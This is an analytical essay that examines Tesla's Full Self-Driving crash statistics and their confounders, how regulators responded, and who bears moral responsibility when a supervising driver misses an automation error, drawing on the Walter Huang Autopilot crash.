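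A poor supervisor may still be safer with the system than without it. Suppose an 85-year-old woman would crash once every 300,000 miles driving by hand, and her car makes a dangerous error every 100,000 miles. If she misses one error in five, she crashes once every 500,000 miles with the system and is safer using it. If she misses half of them, she crashes once every 200,000 miles and should drive by hand or not at all. The average figures for FSD can't show which case applies to her, and neither can her age, since 85-year-olds differ enormously.

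The comparison changes again if she had already given up driving. Without the car she would get lifts, take taxis or stay at home, so using it adds some risk for her and for everyone she drives past. She may reasonably think seeing her grandchildren is worth the risk to herself, but the pedestrians on her route bear a risk without getting that benefit. A driving test taken with the system switched off would not measure whether she can stop it in time.

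## Reading the crash statistics

The nine-times figure that Tesla used to launch version 15 of FSD comes from its own safety report, which it updates every quarter to cover the latest twelve months. Tesla Mag, a French site, reported the October 2026 figures for North America, which were 1,579 major collisions over about 9.48 billion miles driven with FSD engaged.

| Car and driver | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
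|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Tesla from before 2014, driven by hand, without those features | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| Average US vehicle, as estimated by Tesla | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. In a major collision, an airbag or other restraint deploys. In a minor one, the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, but no restraint deploys. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any moment in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had already taken over. It counts every collision, regardless of who caused it.

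The FSD figure is based on 1,579 collisions, so chance could move it by only about 5% either way. The main question is therefore what Tesla compares it with. All of this driving came before version 15 reached customers in November, so the nine-times figure applies to earlier software.

### Where the factor of nine comes from

The ratio of FSD's figure to the US average is 9.1, and it splits into two parts:

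9.1 = 3.1 (Teslas driven by hand against the average vehicle) × 3.0 (FSD against Teslas driven by hand)

Only the factor of 3.0 could be due to FSD, because the factor of 3.1 also applies to owners who never switch FSD on, whatever the reason for it. On its methodology page, Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid". By that reasoning, the company should advertise a factor of three rather than nine.

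Many critics discuss a factor of seven because they were responding to the November 2025 edition. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) lists that edition's figures as 715 major collisions with FSD, or one per 5,109,476 miles, against a US average of one per 698,781 miles. Tesla has since lowered its estimate of the average number of miles between major collisions in the US. With the old estimate, the October 2026 ratio would be 8.6 instead of 9.1.

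A confounder is a difference between two groups, other than the one under study, that could explain their different results. Tesla's method accounts for some confounders but not others.

| Confounder | FSD against the average US vehicle | FSD against Teslas driven by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and equipment | Not handled | Mostly handled |
| Crash definition | Not handled | Handled |
| Road type | Handled only by an estimate | Handled in separate figures, but not in the 3.0 |
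| Who is driving | Not handled | Not handled |
| Weather, traffic and time of day | Not handled | Not handled |
| Takeovers before difficult stretches | Only in the last five seconds | Only in the last five seconds |

### Why the average vehicle is a poor yardstick

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average vehicle on US roads is 12.8, according to Reuters (2026). Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's work for the article, an examination of the company's method published on 28 May. Koopman (2025) pointed out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that essentially every new car is safer than the US average, because cars more than 12 years old often lack safety features that new ones have. Comparing Teslas with the US average therefore doesn't help a buyer choose between a new Tesla and another new car.

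Automatic emergency braking is the clearest example. It works whether FSD is on or off, so the crashes it prevents when people drive by hand shouldn't be credited to FSD. Tesla's table gives a rough idea of how much such features could reduce crashes. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features go 2.4 times as far between major collisions as the company's pre-2014 cars without them. The 9.1 then splits further, into 1.3 × 2.4 × 3.0. The 2.4 isn't a clean measure of emergency braking, because the older cars also differ in age, design and probably in who drives them. But it supports Koopman's argument that much of the advertised gain comes from equipment that works without supervised driving.

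According to Koopman, the IIHS regards features like FSD as conveniences rather than safety features, and its insurance data show nothing special about Teslas' losses. Insurance records are useful because they don't come from the carmaker, but they cover all of a car's driving, and at most about a quarter of Teslas' recent miles were with FSD. Even if FSD halved the collisions on those miles, a typical Tesla's total collisions would fall by only about an eighth, which other differences between brands could easily hide. Goodall's 2023 analysis found more crashes with an automation feature on than off. That comparison is closer to what a buyer needs, but it covered early adopters of an older system.

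Tesla also compares airbag crashes involving its own cars with a much broader group of crashes for the average vehicle. To estimate the US average, Tesla divides the miles that all vehicles drive in a year, including lorries and motorcycles, by the number of vehicles in crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many cars need a tow after a crash too mild to set off an airbag.

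Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid Tesla's comparison for Reuters, using airbag crashes for both Tesla's systems and the average driver. Tesla was then claiming that FSD and Autopilot together were ten times safer, and his calculation reduced that to about three times. Two other researchers checked his calculation and agreed. Benedetti warned that even this result did not mean FSD was three times safer than the average driver, because the method had other flaws.

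His correction changes the US average, not Tesla's own counts, so it should apply roughly to the October 2026 figures too. The 9.1 would fall to about three, and the 3.1-fold difference between hand-driven Teslas and the average vehicle would almost disappear. That is odd, because newer cars with emergency braking should crash less often than average. Tesla's pre-2014 cars would also crash more than twice as often as the average vehicle, which is even stranger.

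Under-reporting may be part of the explanation. Tesla gets data on airbag deployments directly from its cars, but the federal sample includes only crashes known to the police. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. This lowers the US crash rate but not Tesla's, so the corrected factor of three could be too low. Neither version of the US average is reliable enough to support a precise ratio.

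Tesla's other comparisons with the US average rest on even weaker evidence. Federal sources have no count of minor collisions comparable to Tesla's, so the company estimated one by applying the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars to the national figure for major collisions. It estimated the split between highways and other roads in the same way. Its claims of seven times fewer minor collisions and six times fewer collisions off the highway are therefore not based on separate measurements of how often other drivers have such crashes.

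### Comparing FSD with the same cars driven by hand

Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes most of these problems, because the cars have similar equipment and the same sensors record the same kinds of crash. Road type is still a problem, because people use FSD mostly on highways, where major collisions are rarest. Reuters noted that this raised Tesla's older factor of ten, which included Autopilot, a system the company intends only for highways.

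In its *Article 39* dashboard for European regulators, Tesla gives separate North American counts for four types of road, covering January to October 2025.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | By hand: major collisions per million miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 1.8 |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 3.2 |
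| Busier town streets | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 2.0 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.7 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 2.5 |

Over all roads, hand-driven Teslas had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as Teslas using FSD. If people had driven on the same mix of roads as FSD, the ratio would have been 2.0. The October 2026 report probably needs a similar correction, since about 60% of all FSD miles since launch have been outside cities. That would lower its ratio from 3.0 to about 2.3.

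Some difference in vehicle age may also remain, because the dashboard's FSD figures come only from cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer, while its figures for manually driven cars are not limited to that hardware.

Tesla's European data show that crash rates can depend heavily on circumstances other than software. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million miles on European highways, 45% fewer than on North American highways. Teslas using FSD on North American highways had 0.118. The gap between hand-driven cars on the two continents is therefore about as large as the gap between hand-driven and FSD cars in North America. Differences in roads, traffic, speeds and drivers presumably explain most of the gap between continents, and several of these can also differ between FSD and hand-driven miles within North America.

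### Drivers, weather and takeovers

Owners who pay for FSD may not drive like those who don't. Koopman suggests those who pay may be more mature drivers and live in more affluent areas with better roads. Comparing the same owners with FSD on and off would only partly help, because people also choose when to use it. Someone who switches it on after a long day or a few drinks would probably drive worse than usual without it. If many owners do this, Tesla's comparison makes FSD look less beneficial than it is.

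Tesla's fleet figures don't control for weather, which could distort comparisons between FSD and manual driving. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of hand-driven miles are in conditions that quadruple the crash rate, but only 3% of FSD miles are, because glare or heavy rain makes the system unavailable or drivers reluctant to use it. Hand-driven cars would then have about 19% more crashes per mile even if FSD had no effect on safety.

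FSD's crash statistics also look better because drivers take over before difficult stretches. Reuters cites research finding that motorists often avoid using driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. If a driver switches FSD off before confusing roadworks and crashes a minute later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

After a driver takes over, the five-second rule counts a crash against FSD only if it happens within five seconds. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses a 30-second window, which Koopman thinks would probably reveal more crashes to which FSD contributed. Hand-driven Teslas have roughly 15,000 major collisions a year in the United States. If 300 of them happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD was last active, counting them against FSD would cut the 3.0 to about 2.4. The 300 is hypothetical, but Tesla could easily supply the real number. A longer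 window would also wrongly count against FSD a crash in which the driver switches it off normally and hits a gatepost 20 seconds later. Publishing the counts for several windows would show readers how much the choice matters.

Tesla's counts may omit some severe crashes because they depend on the car sending data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it received no data because the damage was too great. Missing crashes have little effect on the comparison between FSD and hand-driven Teslas if both lose data equally often. They distort the comparison with the US average more, because the police still record a crash when a car's transmitter is destroyed.

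A factor of two remains after adjusting for road type. The other confounders could explain all of it if together they made hand-driven miles twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same types of road. Three separate differences of 26% each would be enough, since 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. Differences of that size are quite possible, though nobody has shown that they exist or that they all favour FSD.

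Koopman is right that a like-for-like comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous than driving by hand, but goes too far in concluding that Tesla's report provides no useful information. FSD had at least 40% fewer major collisions than hand-driven Teslas on every type of road. It is hard to see how that could happen if using FSD made ordinary owners several times more likely to crash. The figures are fairly good evidence that the combination of FSD and a supervising driver has not been a disaster on average, and weak evidence that it reduces crashes.

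Changes over time add a little to this evidence. On busier town streets, major collisions with FSD fell from 0.672 per million miles in 2024 to 0.383 in 2025, while the rate for manually driven Teslas fell by only 2%. Tesla also reports that drivers switched FSD off less often. The collision rate would not have dropped like this if growing complacency had cancelled the gains from better software, though the people and streets may also have changed, because FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold. On highways, the rate with FSD rose by 17%, which is well within what chance could produce.

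All of these figures describe safety with ordinary drivers supervising, so they don't show how safe the cars would be without intervention. Ten of the researchers Reuters consulted similarly objected that Tesla is comparing one group of human drivers with another group who have FSD to help them. Benedetti's correction also makes the software's own record look less impressive. With a US average of about one airbag crash per 2 million miles, the car alone would match the average driver only if owners missed about 33% of its dangerous errors, rather than 11%.

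### What Tesla told regulators, and how they replied

Ten of the 11 researchers said Tesla's report amounted to misleading marketing rather than a serious safety investigation. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

In June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had also used its statistics to seek approval abroad. In November 2024, Tesla sent the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, a link to its safety report and wrote that greater use of FSD "leads to safer roads". In April 2026, soon after the Dutch approval, it sent Swedish regulators a presentation that included the factor of seven. Tesla also claimed in the presentation that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries.

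Researchers told Reuters that these claims assumed every US vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, would be replaced with a Tesla at least seven times as safe. The claim about lives also assumes that deaths fall in proportion to crashes that deploy airbags. Tesla's safety report does not count deaths separately, so it cannot be used to test this assumption.

The RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and does its own tests. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that the figures were open to question but had "played no part in the RDW's positive assessment" (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). He refused to pause or reopen the approval.

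The RDW also denied that Tesla had given it misleading data. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that the regulator relied partly on data from Tesla and partly on independent testing. These replies are consistent if the Tesla data came from European tests rather than from the US safety report. The RDW answered the charge that it approved FSD because of a bad statistic, but it didn't defend the statistic.

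The American numbers may have had more influence in Greece, where a regulator explained the country's plan to approve FSD by citing data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a significant drop in accidents. The transport ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla's report. In Norway, Tesla drivers wrote to the authorities in support of FSD, and an official replied that Tesla's figures were "self-produced" and hard to relate to official accident statistics.

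In a letter to NHTSA on 16 June, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked whether the agency had ever evaluated Tesla's claims, the five-second window or the possible loss of data in severe crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla withhold details of the crashes it must report, and requested answers by 6 July.

The senators want all carmakers to disclose the miles driven, number of vehicles, road types, operating conditions and crash severity, along with the data and method behind any public safety claim. Carmakers don't currently have to report to NHTSA how far their cars have driven, so the agency's crash reports provide no official figure to test Tesla's ratios against. NHTSA describes the reports as an early warning of defects and says it did not design them for comparing companies.

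### Tesla's European figures

Since April 2026, Tesla has also gathered crash figures from European customers. The company claims 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD over 102 million km, according to EVWire. This figure is fairer than the nine-times one because it compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, rather than with an ageing national fleet. The July figure was 5.2 times over 65 million km.

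These ratios are based on few collisions. Up to 26 July, Tesla reported none on highways and six on other roads in five countries (EVWire, 2026). A count of six is consistent with a true average from about two to 13, so the real ratio could easily have been half the reported one. With so few collisions, a fall from 5.2 to 4.1 as more driving accumulates is unsurprising and doesn't show that FSD got worse.

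The highway record is harder to attribute to chance. FSD had no collisions in 41.9 million km, while hand-driven Teslas had 88 in 429.3 million km. At the hand-driven rate, FSD would have had between eight and nine, and the chance of none would be about one in 5,000. But selection could explain part of the difference, as it could in North America. These drivers were also new to FSD, and people tend to become less attentive as they get used to such systems. Figures from their second or third year will be more informative about long-term use.

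Karremans said that about 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven 24 million km with the system without notable incident. Manually driven Teslas in Europe would have about four major collisions over that distance. A record with no major collisions would therefore be mildly encouraging, but it is unclear what counted as a notable incident.

### A study that would answer the question

Waymo shows that a maker can produce better crash comparisons. According to Reuters, the company compares its driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for road type and neighbourhood, and uses the same crash outcomes for both. It works with outside researchers and publishes the results in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison is easier for Waymo in one respect, because no passenger decides when the software drives.

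For a supervised system, researchers could pair each trip that began with FSD engaged with one that began by hand, in the same model of car, on the same roads, at a similar hour, in similar weather and preferably with the same driver. They would assign any crash to the way the trip began, even if the driver had since taken over. This handles takeovers better than a window of 5 or 30 seconds after disengagement. If a driver turned off FSD before roadworks and crashed there, the crash would still count against FSD, and the matched hand-driven trips would pass through the same roadworks.

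Matching can't account for everything that leads a person to use FSD on one evening and not the next, but a randomised trial could. Tesla could take owners who don't have FSD, offer it free to a random selection of them, and compare the two groups' crash rates over six months, counting all driving with FSD on or off. Because the offers would be random, the groups should be similar in age, caution, roads and weather. The result would also be close to what a buyer wants to know, which is whether having the system makes a crash less likely.

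Tesla has enough cars for a trial that offers FSD to one group of owners and not to another. If the owners who receive the offer used FSD for half their miles, and FSD halved their major collisions on those miles, they would have 25% fewer major collisions overall. A trial with about 90,000 cars in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If they used FSD for only a quarter of their miles, each group would need about 380,000 cars. Tesla's hand-driven fleet in the United States has over three million cars.

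Whichever design Tesla chose, both groups would need the same definition of a crash, and outsiders would need the data. Definitions vary so much between companies that their records often can't be compared. General Motors, for example, claims no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise. At FSD's highway rate, there would be about 82 major collisions over that distance. But Tesla's count includes crashes that other drivers caused, so the two claims don't show which system is safer.

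Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council told Reuters that Tesla should give its data to a university and let a qualified researcher verify it. Tesla might reasonably object to publishing where its customers drive, but a university could examine the records in confidence and publish only the totals.

Even a good trial would not show whether these systems save lives. At the 2019 US death rate, 90,000 cars driving for six months would be involved in about five deaths, too few to compare death rates. That comparison would take billions of miles of driving, and the manufacturer would probably replace the software several times before its cars had driven that far.

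## Deciding who is morally responsible when a correction is missed

Even an ideal trial of FSD would not show who is to blame for a particular crash. Tesla took a position on that question after the death of Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, on 23 March 2018. Huang was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Model X with Autopilot on. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the road and an exit that branched off to the left. The car sped up from about 63 to 71 mph and hit a damaged crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier.

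This took less than six seconds. The car gave no alert, and Huang neither braked nor steered. A game was running on his phone. The NTSB thought the game had probably distracted him, though the phone's records could not show whether he was holding it, and his wife said he never played while driving.

*Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash* (Korosec, 2018) reprinted Tesla's full statement. The company wrote that moral and legal liability rest on "a broken promise, and there was none here". The reason it gave was that it tells drivers to stay alert with their hands on the wheel, and repeats this every time they switch Autopilot on. Elsewhere in the statement, Tesla said that, according to Huang's family, he knew that Autopilot was imperfect and unreliable at that exact location. Communications of the ACM joined the two passages, so that Huang's knowledge, rather than Tesla's warnings,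 appears to be the company's reason for saying it had kept its promise.

### Tesla's argument from warning and consent

Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A maker is liable for a crash only if it broke a promise.
2. Tesla promised a system that needs an alert driver, and said so repeatedly.
3. Huang knew the system's limits and chose to use it anyway.
4. An alert driver would have avoided the barrier, because the day was clear and he could see several hundred feet ahead.

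So Tesla kept its promise, and Huang died because he didn't do his part.

The NTSB's evidence mostly supports steps 3 and 4. On 27 February and again on 19 March, Autopilot steered left, apparently at the same place, and Huang corrected it within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that it had almost led him to hit the median "again". He knew about the danger and had shown he could deal with it.

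Huang's consent was also better informed than most, since he watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time and belonged to an owners' group. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a "crisis of informed consent", in which drivers use these systems without understanding their limits or learning how to supervise them. That may well be true of many owners, but it is a weak argument against Tesla in his case.

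Tesla had told Huang what to do, but whether telling him was enough is a separate question. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. On a motorway like the one he was driving on, though, the car could go three minutes without detecting a hand on the wheel before it showed its first alert. In the last 19 minutes of his drive, it showed two alerts, one of which progressed to a sound, and neither was about the barrier he hit.

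The argument fails at step 1 because people owe each other many things they have never promised, such as fencing off a hole they have dug in a public footpath. When Huang's car spun back into the traffic, two other cars hit it, and one of their drivers had minor injuries. Tesla had promised that driver nothing. If liability required a broken promise, the company could never be liable to him, or to any pedestrian, however badly it had designed the car.

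Tesla also said that inattention was "the only way" the crash could have happened. But the crash also required the car to steer towards a barrier. Huang's death probably required a third failure, since the NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the barrier's crash cushion had been working. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, the police had not reported the damage, and the highway department had not yet replaced it. Showing that one cause was the driver's fault doesn't clear anyone responsible for the others. Robohub's *Tesla's fatal crash* (2018) criticized Tesla for blaming the dead man and the cushion while praising Autopilot.

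### The driver as a safety component

Moral responsibility for a missed correction depends partly on what the maker claimed was safe. If it claimed that the car was safe without intervention, the car's error counts against that claim whatever the driver was doing. If it claimed that the car was safe with ordinary drivers, that claim already covered their usual lapses, so the maker can hardly treat such a lapse as outside its responsibility. Only a claim that the car was safe with an attentive driver seems to put the blame on the driver, because a crash with an inattentive driver doesn't contradict it.

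Tesla told the NTSB that people could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive. The NTSB described the attentive driver as an "integral system element", which makes the driver's attention a safety component, like the brakes.

When a brake fails, people question how the maker chose and tested it instead of blaming the brake. Blaming a driver makes more sense, because a driver can understand a duty and try harder. But an engineer who fitted a brake that usually faded after half an hour couldn't escape criticism by labelling it "do not fade". If human attention reliably fades under the conditions that a supervised system creates, one has to ask whether it is fair to blame the driver.

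The same question arises with FSD, because owners' corrections improve the crash figures that Tesla advertises. Tesla also counts the crashes that owners failed to prevent, which makes the figures even-handed. But it would be inconsistent to count owners' corrections towards the product's safety and then hold the owner solely responsible for missing one.

### When a driver deserves blame

Moral philosophers usually blame someone for a harm only if three conditions are met. The person must have known, or been in a position to know, that they were risking the harm. They must have had enough control to prevent it. They must also have had a fair opportunity to avoid it, meaning that avoiding it was not unreasonably hard for someone in their situation. Someone who lacked control at the time can still be to blame because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake quickly, but he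 is to blame because he chose to drink and then drive.

Suppose three drivers, in separate cars, are supervising the same system when it fails to stop for someone on a crossing. The first is watching a film. The second has stopped paying close attention after hours in which the car made no mistakes. The third is attentive but has only half a second between the first sign of trouble and the collision.

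| | Watching a film | Attention lapsed after hours | Attentive, with half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the risk | Yes, unless misled about the system | In general, but not that she had stopped paying attention | Yes |
| Could have prevented the crash | Yes | Physically, yes | No |
| Had a fair opportunity | Yes | Doubtful | No |

The film-watcher is clearly to blame. His best defence, that he thought the car could drive itself, is hard to believe if the screen displayed a warning to the contrary every time he set off. In a similar case in Tempe, Arizona, five days before Huang died, a test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a pedestrian while its operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was paid to supervise the car, so her duty to watch was even clearer than an owner's. The NTSB still listed Uber's inadequate safeguards against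 operators' complacency among the contributing factors. Blaming the company as well doesn't reduce the operator's blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity.

The driver whose attention lapsed is the hardest to judge. Research on vigilance suggests that most people in her position would drift. If 60 out of 100 conscientious drivers would have missed the same pedestrian after the same uneventful journey, we can infer little from her mistake about how much she cared about other people's safety. She also can't simply decide to notice that she has stopped paying attention, because noticing requires the attention she has lost. A sleepy driver usually feels sleepy and is to blame for carrying on, but a complacent driver has less warning because nothing feels wrong. She bears some blame if she had often caught herself drifting and did nothing about it.

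The driver with half a second deserves no blame for the crash, because even alert drivers tend to need about a second and a half to respond. She could not be expected to brake earlier just in case, since the car had not yet done anything unusual, and a driver who acts before every possible error is driving the car herself. According to AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, Koopman has proposed that the duty of care should return to the human only ten seconds after the car asks them to take over or they ignore its monitoring warnings. The ten-second figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the attentive driver here got no request or warning.

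Huang falls somewhere between the film-watcher and the driver whose attention lapsed. If the NTSB is right about the game, he chose his distraction, and at a place he knew was dangerous, which is a reason to blame him that doesn't apply to a driver whose attention drifted. The game had also been active while Autopilot was on during his commute on each of the four previous days, including 19 March, when he corrected the car and texted his friend. He may have taken that as evidence that he could play the game and still correct the car.

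### Too much blame, or nobody to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people who supervise automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, according to AutoVision News, the human operator of a complex automated system takes the brunt of the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions. This protects the reputations of the machine and its maker.

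Mukherjee and colleagues, citing a 2022 study by Beckers and colleagues, say that people blame drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes the drivers had little ability to prevent. But *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) points out that people sometimes blame someone less if they think that person couldn't perform the action reliably. If so, a juror who learns how badly people supervise reliable machines may become more lenient towards a driver who missed a correction.

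Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a danger, but it doesn't show that any particular driver is a victim of it. Blaming the driver who had half a second to react would be a clear example, because she would be answering for something she couldn't control. Blaming the driver who was watching a film would be an example only if people didn't also ask about the car's role.

Philosophers also worry about the opposite outcome, a "responsibility gap", in which someone is harmed and nobody can fairly be blamed. In the earlier example, the driver with half a second to react did nothing wrong, and the engineers didn't program the car to ignore that pedestrian. The software learned from a vast number of examples, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that it would fail at that crossing. It can then look as if no one is responsible for the death. Mukherjee and colleagues locate the gap in the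 difference between what designers assume a supervisor will do and what people do in practice.

Some deaths are nobody's fault, but the gap in responsibility here seems to come from looking only at the last few seconds before the crash. The maker could not predict that particular error, but it knew there would be errors and decided to rely on an untrained person to catch them. It can be responsible for that decision. Even a maker that did nothing wrong may still be responsible for giving the family an explanation and stopping the error from happening again.

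### Meaningful human control

One proposal for closing such gaps is to require "meaningful human control" over automated systems. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) locates the idea's origin in the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into a theory with two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. The *tracing* condition requires that responsibility for what the system does can be traced to at least one human who designed, deployed or used it.

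People other than the driver are also relevant. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts about an automated car stuck behind a cyclist on a road where double yellow lines forbid overtaking, while its passenger has to be on time for a meeting. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rule. A car that tracked only the passenger's wish to be on time would fail the condition, because the cyclist also has reasons.

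Huang's car failed the tracking condition because nobody had a reason for it to be in that triangle. Huang wanted to stay on the motorway, and the road's designers had built the triangle to keep cars out. Whether the car met the tracing condition is less clear. Tesla traced responsibility to Huang, who knew about the problem and had twice corrected it. But the condition would be useless if a maker could meet it by naming someone in the manual. Later versions of the theory therefore add that people need enough ability and authority to control the outcome. The driver with half a second to respond lacks that ability, so responsibility for her crash would have to be traced to someone at the maker.

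In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested how much control drivers feel they have. In a driving simulator, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets travelled along a winding two-way road. The car held 50 km/h by itself, and the participants had no pedals but had to help steer it past slower traffic. In every automated trial, the car failed without warning to allow for a motorcyclist and would hit the rider unless the participant steered away. The researchers had told participants that the automation might make such errors and that they had to intervene if it did.

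Each participant did four trials with each of two kinds of steering. In shared control, the person and the automation both pushed on the wheel constantly, and the person felt what the automation was doing. In traded control, the automation steered alone until the person pushed hard enough to take over, which is closer to how a supervised car usually works. With shared control, people reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster and stayed further from a collision. They also rated their control higher, although the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

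Participants felt highly responsible with both kinds of steering, even though one kind slowed their reactions. George and colleagues think that telling people beforehand that they were responsible was enough to make them accept it, even where the system may have limited their ability to fulfil that responsibility. So a driver who says "it was my fault" after a crash has not shown that it was. People who reacted more slowly also tended to report more control. The researchers had predicted the opposite and have no settled explanation, but a late reaction may need a larger movement, which may make people feel more in charge.

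This was a small study of people aged 23 to 36 from one university community, in a simulator where nobody could get hurt. The data confirmed one of the 15 links the researchers predicted between behaviour and feelings. The study is better evidence that a feeling of control can mislead than of how owners behave on the road.

### The case for holding drivers responsible

An owner chooses whether to switch the system on and can drive by hand at any moment, whereas Uber's test operator was doing her job. The car has warned the owner, and if she knows that her mind wanders, she can leave the system off. On this argument, even the driver whose attention lapsed had a fair opportunity to avoid the crash, because hours earlier she could have chosen not to use the system.

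A driver's decision to switch on a driver-assistance system can make her culpable for a lapse that commonly comes with using it only if that decision was unreasonable. Tesla tells its customers that driving with FSD is several times safer than driving by hand, and an owner who believes this may switch it on to protect other people. If her decision was unreasonable because people like her can't supervise such a system, then the maker shouldn't be offering it to them.

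Owners still have a duty to take precautions. An owner can put her phone away, stop for breaks, and take the wheel where the car has made mistakes before. Huang could have steered by hand for the few seconds it took to pass that exit. Owners who skip these easy precautions deserve blame for skipping them, and they deserve more if they defeat the car's safeguards. Mukherjee and colleagues draw on interviews with 103 Tesla users to argue that misuse comes from the design and its surroundings rather than from individual recklessness. But they also report that some of those users knowingly broke the rules for intended use, which is hard to attribute entirely to the design.

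Removing blame might also make drivers less careful. In the simulator study, several people said that distrusting the automation, or knowing they were accountable, made them feel more responsible. The prospect of blame probably helps keep people off their phones, but it can do much less to stop their minds from wandering. The risk of dying already gives motorway drivers a very strong reason to watch the road, and their attention still lapses.

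A company that can blame the driver for every missed correction has less reason to prevent the errors or improve its monitoring. Even good corrections can do harm. Mukherjee and colleagues, citing Stilgoe, report that people who compensate for a machine's flaws can hide them from its maker and from regulators. When Huang corrected his car in February and March, he prevented two possible crashes, so there was no crash to investigate.

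### People who agreed to nothing

Tesla's statements about warnings and knowledge concern the driver, so they can't justify a risk to people outside the car, such as the pedestrian in Tempe. In its defence, Tesla cited Huang's knowledge of the dangerous exit. If Huang knew of the danger, he knowingly exposed the injured man in the other car to it, which is worse from that man's point of view but doesn't settle what Tesla owed him.

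Huang's family sued in 2019, and their lawyer accused Tesla of "beta testing its Autopilot software on live drivers", according to Fortune's *Tesla Sued Over Fatal Crash Blamed on Alleged Autopilot Malfunction* (2019). Tesla did call the feature "Beta" and told drivers it used the word to encourage vigilance. Drivers at least saw the label, but if this was a test, everyone near the car was part of it without knowing.

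Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to the risks of ordinary traffic. People put up with those risks partly because most of them impose similar risks on others and get something in return. People outside the car therefore have little reason to object to a supervised system that leaves them at least as safe as before, even without their consent. But if the system makes them less safe so that owners can relax, the owners' consent is irrelevant.

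Mukherjee and colleagues describe a man having a heart attack who used FSD for the 13 miles to a hospital emergency room, and they credit it with saving his life. He was in no state to supervise properly. If he couldn't have corrected anything, the risk to him and the people along his route depended on how often the car would crash without correction. At one crash every 10,000 miles, the risk was about 1 in 770. At one every million miles, it was about 1 in 77,000. Few people would blame a frightened man either way, but the people along his route would have much better reason to accept the second risk, and they might reasonably ask why he didn't call an ambulance.

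### Responsibility for the role itself

A driver is responsible for one car on one journey, while a maker decides what millions of people will have to do. Suppose a million owners each meet one dangerous error a year, and one in 50 of those errors is missed and causes a collision. The maker can't know who will be in the 20,000 collisions, but it can know roughly how many there will be. If stricter monitoring cut the share of missed errors to one in 100, there would be 10,000 fewer collisions, a reduction no individual owner could achieve, however conscientious.

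The conditions for blame can also be applied to this decision. Tesla had reason to know about the problem before Huang died. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that six carmakers find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. By 2020, all but Tesla had officially replied. An article in Communications of the ACM argues more generally that nearly 70 years of research on people and automation had made such crashes foreseeable.

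Tesla also had control, since it can update its cars remotely. It delivered one 2018 software version to 99.8% of its American cars in about a year. After Huang's crash it shortened the time before the hands-off alerts, and by 2020 its cars in Europe met a rule that requires a visual alert within 15 seconds. Tesla could have alerted American drivers sooner than it did in March 2018, although the NTSB doubted that even the shorter intervals would prevent most crashes.

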